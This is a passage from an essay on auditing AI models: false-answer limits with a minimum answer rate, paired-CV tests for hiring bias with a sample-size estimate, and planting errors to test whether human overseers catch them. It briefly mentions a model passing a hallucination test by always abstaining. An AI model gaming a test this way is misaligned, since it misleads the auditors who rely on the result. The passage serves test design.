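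For hallucination, the standard could limit the share of a model's answers that are false and require it to answer a minimum share of the questions, so that it can't pass by always abstaining. Models still get many difficult questions wrong, so a few hundred are often enough to show that a model hasn't met a strict standard.

For bias in hiring, an auditor could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and require the gap in interview rates to be less than one percentage point. If the name changes the decision in 9% of pairs, equally often in each direction, the auditor needs about

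0.09 · (1.96/0.01)² ≈ 3,500

pairs to rule out a larger gap with 95% confidence. This is affordable for a company that screens applicants, and it could repeat the test whenever the model changed. It would have to use realistic prompts, since the hiring gaps appeared only when researchers added the details of a real employer. It would also have to decide whether changing 9% of decisions because of a name is acceptable when the changes cancel out.

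Oversight needs a different kind of test. Researchers could plant errors in a long piece of work by an AI system and measure how many the overseers find with their usual AI assistance. If the overseers found most of the errors in work just beyond their own ability, that would be evidence that the oversight method works at least up to that level. For work beyond every human expert, nobody could be sure that a planted error was really an error, or how many others the work already contained.
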